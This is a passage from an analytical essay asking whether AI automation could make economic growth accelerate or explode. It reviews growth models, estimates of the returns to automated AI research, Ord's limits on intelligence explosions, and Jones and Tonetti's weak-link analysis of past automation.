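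One alternative is that 2 percent is a normal rate to which economies return. Growth in Jones's model also returns to a steady rate, but that rate depends on how fast research effort grows. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers is enough for constant growth, so the twentyfold increase in research effort should have made growth rise sharply, but it did not. Later economists proposed that growth depends on the number of researchers per product, which could stay constant as the economy expands because a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products.

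If this version were right, the third premise would be doubtful. A larger workforce would develop more kinds of products but not make any of them improve faster, so adding machine researchers might not speed up growth either. The theory implies that research productivity for individual products and firms should hold steady, but Bloom and colleagues found it falling almost everywhere they looked. Fort and colleagues' patent data are more favourable to the theory, since firms seem to get as many patents from their research as before, but patent counts don't show whether each patent still contributes as much to growth.

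Despite the long record of 2 percent growth, even Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

The historian Andrey Korotayev expects the opposite. He believes that the long acceleration has reached, or nearly reached, an inflection point, after which the pace of change will decline for good. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, starts from a list of milestones used by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He finds that their frequency closely follows a simple formula:

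milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives one milestone every 14 years in 2000 and one every two years in 2025. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov implies that the rate of milestones becomes infinite in 2027, about the same date as in von Foerster's population curve. Korotayev takes this agreement as evidence of a real pattern in how life and society develop.

The close fit is less impressive than it seems, because someone had to choose the milestones. People know recent history in more detail and tend to divide it more finely, which would make milestones appear to crowd together towards the present whatever the true pace of change. The formula also cannot predict what happens after 2029, because it then gives a negative number of milestones per year. Kurzweil expects technology to advance far faster after the singularity and Korotayev expects it to slow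 down, but neither forecast can come from the formula.

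## Would machines that do human work restart the acceleration?

Richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. According to the fourth premise, they could instead turn it into machines that do human work. If these machines served only as workers, capital could grow without a shortage of labour. That can raise the growth rate, but it doesn't make the rate keep rising. For growth to accelerate, the machines would also have to do research, so that a larger economy again produced more ideas.

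### Machines as workers

A standard equation for output (Y) combines technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

The exponents follow *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reviews the arguments on both sides. If labour and technology stay fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 23 percent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Multiplying capital by ten only doubles output.

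Capital grows by what the economy invests and shrinks by what wears out:

growth rate of K = share of output invested × Y / K − depreciation

Today's capital is worth roughly three years of output. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by 25/3 − 5, or 3.3 percent a year. But output grows more slowly than capital, so capital rises toward five years of output. At that level, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. By then capital has doubled, and output has risen by about a quarter.

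If machines can do everything that workers do, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so the ratio of capital to output stays the same however much capital there is. Because capital no longer has diminishing returns, the economy can keep growing at a constant rate without more people or new ideas.

That rate may be ordinary. If capital is still worth three years of output, growth is 3.3 percent a year, about the world economy's current rate. For growth of 30 percent, each year's investment has to equal 35 percent of the capital stock, because 5 percent replaces capital lost to depreciation. Investing a quarter of output achieves this only if machines produce output worth their own cost in about 0.7 years. Replacing labour is therefore not enough for 30 percent growth, because the machines must also be cheap or very productive.

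Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap. They treat a machine worker as something investors can buy, at a price that covers the computing needed for one person's work. Ignoring depreciation, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent if:

cost of a machine worker < $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

With a quarter of output invested, the limit is about $21,000. The table applies the same model to other prices and subtracts 5 percent for depreciation.

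| Cost of a machine worker | Time for capital to produce its own cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 3.3 years | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 1.5 years | 11% |
| $15,000 | 0.7 years | 33% |
| $5,000 | 0.3 years | 76% |

Their own estimate is $15,000 for enough hardware to match a human brain. When they wrote, a dollar of AI hardware bought about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. They divided Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, equivalent to 3 × 10^22 calculations a year, by that figure.

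This is a weak basis for a growth forecast. If the software needed ten times as much computing as a brain does, the economy would grow by only 2.5 percent, as in the first row of the table. The price also leaves out the robot bodies that many jobs would require. And while 5 percent depreciation may suit buildings, owners replace computer chips within several years. If AI hardware lost a quarter of its value annually, growth at $15,000 per worker would be about 19 percent instead of 33. But hardware keeps getting cheaper. In a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, output grows by 4.3 percent a year while machines do only the jobs that suit them best. Once they do most jobs, output grows roughly as fast as computers improve, 40 percent a year in his example.

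Rapid growth of the machine workforce is one of three routes to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Another is a burst of automation that raises output once. If machines made the economy ten times as productive over nine years, output would grow by about 29 percent a year. Over fifty years, the same gain would be only 4.7 percent a year, so this route depends on how fast firms adopt the machines. The growth would also end when the automation did. Neither route requires new ideas. The third route, increasing returns, most closely resembles the historical loop.

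### Machines as researchers

When people did all the research and families had more children as output rose, research effort grew with the economy. Machines could restore that link, because a richer economy could buy more of them and use them for research.

Growth then accelerates if doubling both capital and research effort more than doubles output, because the next doubling comes sooner. If output less than doubles, growth fades. In Jones's equation for ideas, λ reflects the effect of extra researchers and φ the effect of past discoveries. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/(1−φ)). Bloom and colleagues' measurements of American research put λ/(1−φ) at about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises technology by about 25 percent.

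| Who does the work | Effect of twice the capital | Effect of twice the research | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 1.23 times | 1.25 times | 1.54 times |
| Machines | 2 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |

The first row shows why capital and technology alone did not make growth accelerate after births fell. In the second row, output grows by more than the inputs even though ideas are getting much harder to find. Even if land, energy or anything else in fixed supply made extra machines less useful, growth would still accelerate as long as capital's exponent in the output equation stayed above 0.68, or above 0.75 with Roodman's less favourable estimate of φ.

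However, an economy can have increasing returns and still accelerate slowly. Suppose machines do all the work, capital is worth three years of output, and technology initially improves by 1 percent a year. Growth starts at 4.3 percent a year. With λ at 1 and the other figures as before, it passes 10 percent after a little over 30 years and 30 percent after a little over 50. If machines produced output worth their cost in 0.7 years, growth would exceed 30 percent from the start. How soon growth becomes explosive therefore depends largely on the price of machines.

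Davidson's argument from standard growth models rests on this kind of reasoning. Like his historical argument, it depends on increasing returns to inputs that people can accumulate. For readers who trust neither kind of model, he adds an argument from ignorance. Growth rates have risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. He considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and thinks the same of stagnation.

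In these calculations, machines replace workers all at once, but Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates a gradual change. Investment buys computing power, better algorithms make it more effective, and together these determine how many of the economy's tasks machines can do. Automation raises output, which funds more computing power. As mentioned earlier, growth in GATE reaches 30 percent by 2035. That timing depends heavily on how much computing power it would take to automate every task, which nobody knows.

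### AI that improves AI

Machines may take over AI research before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers and many of its results are easy to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could speed up AI progress without new chips. Better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI researchers, or faster ones, which then find still better algorithms. If AI systems could match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company that now employs thousands of people could run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers.

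Whether progress accelerates depends on the same λ/(1−φ) as before, which researchers in this field call the returns to research effort. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if the value is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. At 0.5, they can run only 1.4 times as many. The value for the American economy is 0.32, well below 1, so it needs growth in capital to make up the difference. AI software would have to exceed 1 without that growth.

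The usual estimate divides past growth in the quality of algorithms by past growth in the research inputs behind them, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. Both are hard to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. They also conclude that research effort has roughly tripled each year, since staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. The table divides each estimate by this growth in research effort. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

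| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The figures lie on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether automated AI research would accelerate or fade. Chan and colleagues cite more favourable estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it, but it measures effort by the number of human researchers and leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. Cunningham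 and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of its products used 10 percent.

A shortage of chips for experiments could stop the loop, since automating the researchers would not add any. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn what works from small experiments, but nobody has shown whether they can.

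Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. But a large training run can take three months or more, so AI developers would have to shorten these runs or find ways around them.

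### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Even if better software alone could not sustain the acceleration, AI might also help design better chips and generate the revenue to make more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects together. In the model, progress in one research field raises productivity in the others, and higher output funds more research in all fields. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns, so a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own may still contribute to explosive growth.

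Their simulation fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and it reaches a singularity within six years. They based it on recent trends in AI progress, so the uncertainty about returns to AI research applies here too. Still, it suggests that growth might accelerate before machines do most of the economy's work. Tasks that resist automation don't change the result if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough.

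Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more chips of an existing design doesn't require new ideas, so diminishing returns to research can't stop it. Chip production is also the slowest loop, since factories take years to build, whereas a company can put better software to work almost immediately.

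### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as Kremer's and Roodman's did. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI research proceeds in rounds, since each system has to help build its successor before that successor can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

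He uses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do all the work of improving the computers they run on. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which speed is infinite.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the chips. After four years, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They then become 16 times faster every year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

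Ord proves that, in general, if the rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. The growth rate may still rise for a time, but even a rise from 10 to 20 to 30 percent a month would not mean a singularity was coming.

He expects progress to continue at first at the pace of human research, then accelerate as machines shorten each round. When the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects progress to settle at a faster constant rate and finally level off near some limit, which might come from the hardware, the training data or intelligence itself. The early part of this path looks like one of Hanson's growth modes replacing another, with acceleration only during the changeover. A loop between output and ideas could therefore produce either a long acceleration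 or, if the links in the loop have a maximum speed, a jump in the growth rate.

Ord's result rules out infinite growth but still allows explosive growth. An economy growing by 30 percent a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, long enough for many three-month rounds.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now delegate much of their research work to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks ranging from debugging to running experiments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the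 smaller Luna model*.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. Researchers' impressions are not much better evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before machines did all of it.

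Tests against human researchers give mixed results. Anthropic compared its models with people on decisions that arise in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

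OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to research, but the growth in use doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

Much of the data that could settle this question exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report measures such as the share of research contributions that comes from AI and how fast algorithms are improving.

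AI may speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas, but such help has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at half the efficiency the hardware allows, so AI can at most double its speed. They expect spurts of progress as AI improves the parts of the research process where success is easy to check, followed by slowdowns when the other parts limit the overall pace.

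### Faster progress is not yet acceleration

Even if AI doubles the speed of its own progress, that progress may then settle at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback from better AI to faster AI research must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency. They assume returns to research of 1, so that efficiency gain takes about 15 percent more research effort. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

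For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to productivity was close to zero, so each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent. They consider even this figure very likely too high.

A loop of that strength would be too weak to run away, but it could still make AI progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be without the loop. Since 9 percent is about 0.6 of 15 percent, each improvement would lead to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original improvement.

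I would not put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 percent, though. If returns to research were 2.1, the highest value in the table above, the threshold would be only about 7 percent and the loop would already exceed it. The loop might still fall short of that lower threshold if the survey exaggerates the benefit as much as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. They also think the benefit of each point is increasing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

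### From faster AI to a faster economy

Progress in AI could accelerate without much effect on world output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could speed up its own development with only the narrow kind. It might become superb at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at work that requires judgement or physical experiments. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at tasks with no clear way to rate the results.

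In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if machines can do all kinds of work, a tenfold fall in the price of a machine worker makes capital grow about five times as fast, before depreciation. Better algorithms could therefore make machines cheap enough for explosive growth. If machines can do only some tasks, the gain may be far smaller, because output still depends on the tasks they can't do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI research to spill over into science and technology generally. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that the cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's. They expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

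If a hundred years of 2 percent annual growth happened in ten years, the economy would grow 22 percent a year. To reach that rate, it would also have to build factories and put inventions to use ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

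The AI industry can keep growing without a wider boom as long as customers and investors pay for its chips. But if the industry spent 1 percent of world output and doubled its spending every year while output stayed the same, it would need all of that output in less than seven years. Well before then, either AI would have to raise output substantially or the industry's spending would have to grow more slowly.

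## Why has past automation not sped up growth?

Machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries. Power looms took over weaving, combine harvesters threshing, and software much of the work of typists and travel agents. Yet growth in American income per person has stayed near 2 percent a year. If automation speeds up growth, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the puzzle with computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of inventions that transformed the economy, from electric light to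 the internet, apparently without changing its long-run growth rate. Many of them also automated parts of research, so machines have long helped produce ideas.

Perhaps growth would have slowed without these inventions, since ideas were getting harder to find. AI might then be the next such invention and keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. But it doesn't explain why such an enormous improvement in computing added so little to growth. A better explanation starts with the work machines could not do.

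### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring had turned brittle in the cold. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. The accident partly inspired the "O-ring theory" of economic development that Michael Kremer, who also built the population model, published in 1993. Economists now call an essential task a weak link if it limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become.

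How tightly a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose a firm's output depends equally on two tasks, done in amounts a and b:

output = ((a^ρ + b^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 / (1/a + 1/b). If both amounts start at 1, output is 1. The table shows how output changes as the first task improves and the second stays the same.

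| σ | First task doubles | First task rises tenfold | First task becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | infinite |

A doubling has a similar effect in every row, but the effects of very large improvements, the kind AI might bring, differ far more between rows. When σ is below 1, even an infinite improvement in one task has a finite effect, and when σ is 0.3, the firm gets nearly all of that effect from the first tenfold improvement.

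Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. One review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because these estimates also include firms replacing labour by automating whole tasks.

Spending on computers provides more direct evidence. The share of American business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent. Over the same decades, computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

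### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' wages still have to rise with wages elsewhere, or the musicians would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, as does any service whose productivity rises slowly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

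It also affects the whole economy's growth. Suppose people spend half their money on tasks that machines do and half on tasks that people do. Suppose also that machines get 4 percent better every year, people don't improve, and σ is 0.3.

| Year | Share of spending on machine tasks | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.2% |

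The machines improve as fast in year 100 as in year 0. But their products have become so cheap that further improvement adds little to growth, because nearly all spending goes to work that never becomes more productive. As Jones (2025) summarises Baumol's point, growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model machines also keep taking over new tasks, which can offset the cost disease. Each new task adds to the share of income that goes to capital, while falling prices for the older machine tasks reduce it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the two effects can balance. Income per person then grows at a steady rate:

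growth rate = automation rate / (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. If machines automate half of those tasks, twice as many people can work on each task that is left, and fewer weak links hold output back. With σ at 0.3, output eventually rises 2.7-fold, provided the economy builds enough machines.

An automation rate of 1.7 percent a year with σ at 0.3 gives growth of 2.4 percent. The model can therefore explain why two centuries of automation did not speed up growth. Growth speeds up only if machines take over the remaining tasks at a rising rate. If they eventually take over every task in both research and production, growth can explode, as in the previous section's models.

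The tasks left to people come to dominate the economy. By one estimate, people did 67 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and earned 65 percent of its income. In 2023 they did only 19 percent of the tasks but still earned 58 percent of the income. Radiologists are an example on a smaller scale. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and doing it faster makes the rest of their work more valuable.

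### How much growth came from automation?

Those estimates of who does which tasks come from *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which the National Bureau of Economic Research published as a working paper in November 2026. The numbers changed considerably between drafts, and those below are from the March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

Jones and Tonetti separate three sources of TFP growth: machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else. Official statistics give output, capital, labour and the income each earns, but nobody had recorded which tasks machines did in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature for this information.

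They first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in a sector, such as assembling engines or managing the factory for car making. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 as well as today. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines did at dates about a decade apart, and took a simple average. For American business as a whole, the average rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share done by people fell by about 1.7 percent a year.

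A standard measure of labour's productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. By the formula above, automation at 1.7 percent a year accounts for 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 points a year for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so better machines must have contributed about 1.3 points. Only 35 percent of income went to machines, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to contribute that much.

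This is a minimum, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines. Long division, for example, is hard for people because evolution prepared them for tasks like walking and seeing instead.

The finding that people hardly improved leaves out the effect of longer schooling, which the official figures had already removed. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

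| Sector | Years | TFP growth per year | Automation rate per year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
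| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows the results of a thought experiment in which machines keep improving at their historical pace, but firms automate no new tasks after the first year. In business as a whole, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since 1950 would not have occurred. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but their share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, much as in the table on the cost disease.

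A firm replaces a worker when a machine can do the job for the same cost, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, as the machine's productivity grows faster than the worker's. With a lead of 3.6 percentage points a year, the machine's productivity relative to the worker's roughly doubles within twenty years.

Nearly all of this depends on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, machines' lead over people in business as a whole drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most past growth could have come from people and other sources. Lowering σ to 0.1 matters less, since the lead is still 2.2 points and the lost growth 57 percent. In a disclaimer to the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

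Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution* offers an independent check on ChatGPT's figure and does not support it. Hanson and a co-author found no net change over two decades in how automated American jobs were overall, though they suspect that changes in how people use the word "automated" may hide some change. Both results can be right, because a task that a machine takes over completely drops out of the job, and people who describe the job afterwards no longer count it. In that case, job data can't confirm ChatGPT's figure either.

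### What if machines became infinitely productive?

The same equations give an upper limit on what AI could add by perfecting a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy's costs and become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, it would raise output by 0.9 percent. Workers earn about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning work that could be done remotely on a computer. With σ at 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent (a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7)).

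| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half the economy | 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| All but a twentieth | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

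These are single gains, not yearly ones. Spread over twenty years, a gain of a fifth adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

The formula also leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If everyone freed from cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the number of people doing them, and worked as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. The actual gain would be smaller than 48 percent, since an accountant can't immediately do an electrician's job, but it could exceed 19 percent.

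The choice of σ matters even more, and Jones and Tonetti have since lowered it to 0.2, according to a July 2026 post by Peter McCluskey on the blog Bayesian Investor. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports one consequence from their paper. If tasks worth 1 percent of the economy become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. With σ at 0.3, the same formula gives a fall of about 39 percent. Firms would soon move workers to the damaged tasks, so output would not stay that low. A value of σ that suits the first week after a breakdown may be too low for changes that take decades, which give people time to find ways around a weak link.

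### Two simulations

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model and let machines take over new tasks. They use Jones's equation for ideas, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. A fixed share of output goes to research, and each new idea improves machines much more than it improves people. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Automation raises output, which funds more research, and the resulting ideas lead to more automation.

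In the first simulation, AI continues the past pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people throughout the economy. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the paper's introduction, although its chart shows growth reaching that rate closer to 2060. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant 2 percent growth.

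The second simulation treats AI as a break with the past by assuming that machines in every industry improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Both simulations begin in 2020. American incomes have grown much more slowly than 4.2 percent a year since then, so the second simulation makes more sense as a path that might start later. It would take about twenty years to reach 10 percent growth and another twenty to reach infinity.

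Some of these results rose and others fell across successive drafts. The gain by 2060 from continuing the past pattern fell from 19 percent in January to 15 percent in Jones's slides of May 2026. According to Balsinde (2026), a summary in *Past Automation and Future AI* of a February talk, explosive growth was 75 years away. The faster simulation first appeared in the March draft, and its growth rate for 2040 had risen from 9.6 to 13 percent by May.

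The two simulations differ so much because of the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. If total output rises by 1 percent, the extra research, automation and investment it pays for eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. As with the returns to AI research, the threshold is 1: growth explodes if Φ is above it and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below it. A rough formula links it to the past:

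Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year and output grows by 3 percent, Φ is 0.95 at an automation rate of 1.7 percent and 2.06 at the computer industry's rate of roughly 4 percent.

With Φ at 0.95, the past pattern is only just too weak to produce explosive growth. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, economic growth would rise over centuries toward 19 percent. With Φ at 0.9 it would rise toward only 9 percent, and with Φ slightly above 1 it would rise without limit. No estimate based on ChatGPT's account of the 1950s can settle which of these values is right, but the answer hardly affects this century because a loop so close to the threshold accelerates very slowly.

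Weak links also delay the explosion in the faster simulation. Φ − 1 plays the same role here as the scale exponent B in Roodman's curve, so the earlier shortcut applies and gives a time to explosion of 1/(1.06 × 4.2 percent), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the tasks still done by humans limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

### The last tasks

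Whether growth explodes depends in the end on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three different endings.

| What happens to human tasks | If AI continues the past pattern | If every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Growth explodes, but more than 75 years from now | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Their number shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Growth rises slowly toward 19% | Growth explodes |
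| 3 percent of tasks stay human forever | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

In the bottom row, the machines become so productive that only the human tasks limit growth, which falls to the rate at which people improve. Output may still become very large before that happens. In the left-hand column, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

We can't tell from the data since 1950 which ending to expect. All three fit equally well, because machines had not come near the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Some of these are harder to automate than others. Replacing electricians with robots is an engineering problem, but better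 engineering may not be enough to replace professional athletes, because fans may simply want to watch people.

Permanent human tasks also differ in how essential they are. Such a task limits growth only if people can't readily substitute other things for it as those things become plentiful. If people would accept less human-played sport in exchange for more of other things, the elasticity of substitution (σ) for that task is above 1, and it isn't a weak link.

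Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026, though the company approached him only after he had finished the article containing this forecast.

### Is AI different from earlier machines?

The objection from history is strongest if AI takes over tasks at about the same pace as past automation. Critics of Jones and Tonetti argue that it will not. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

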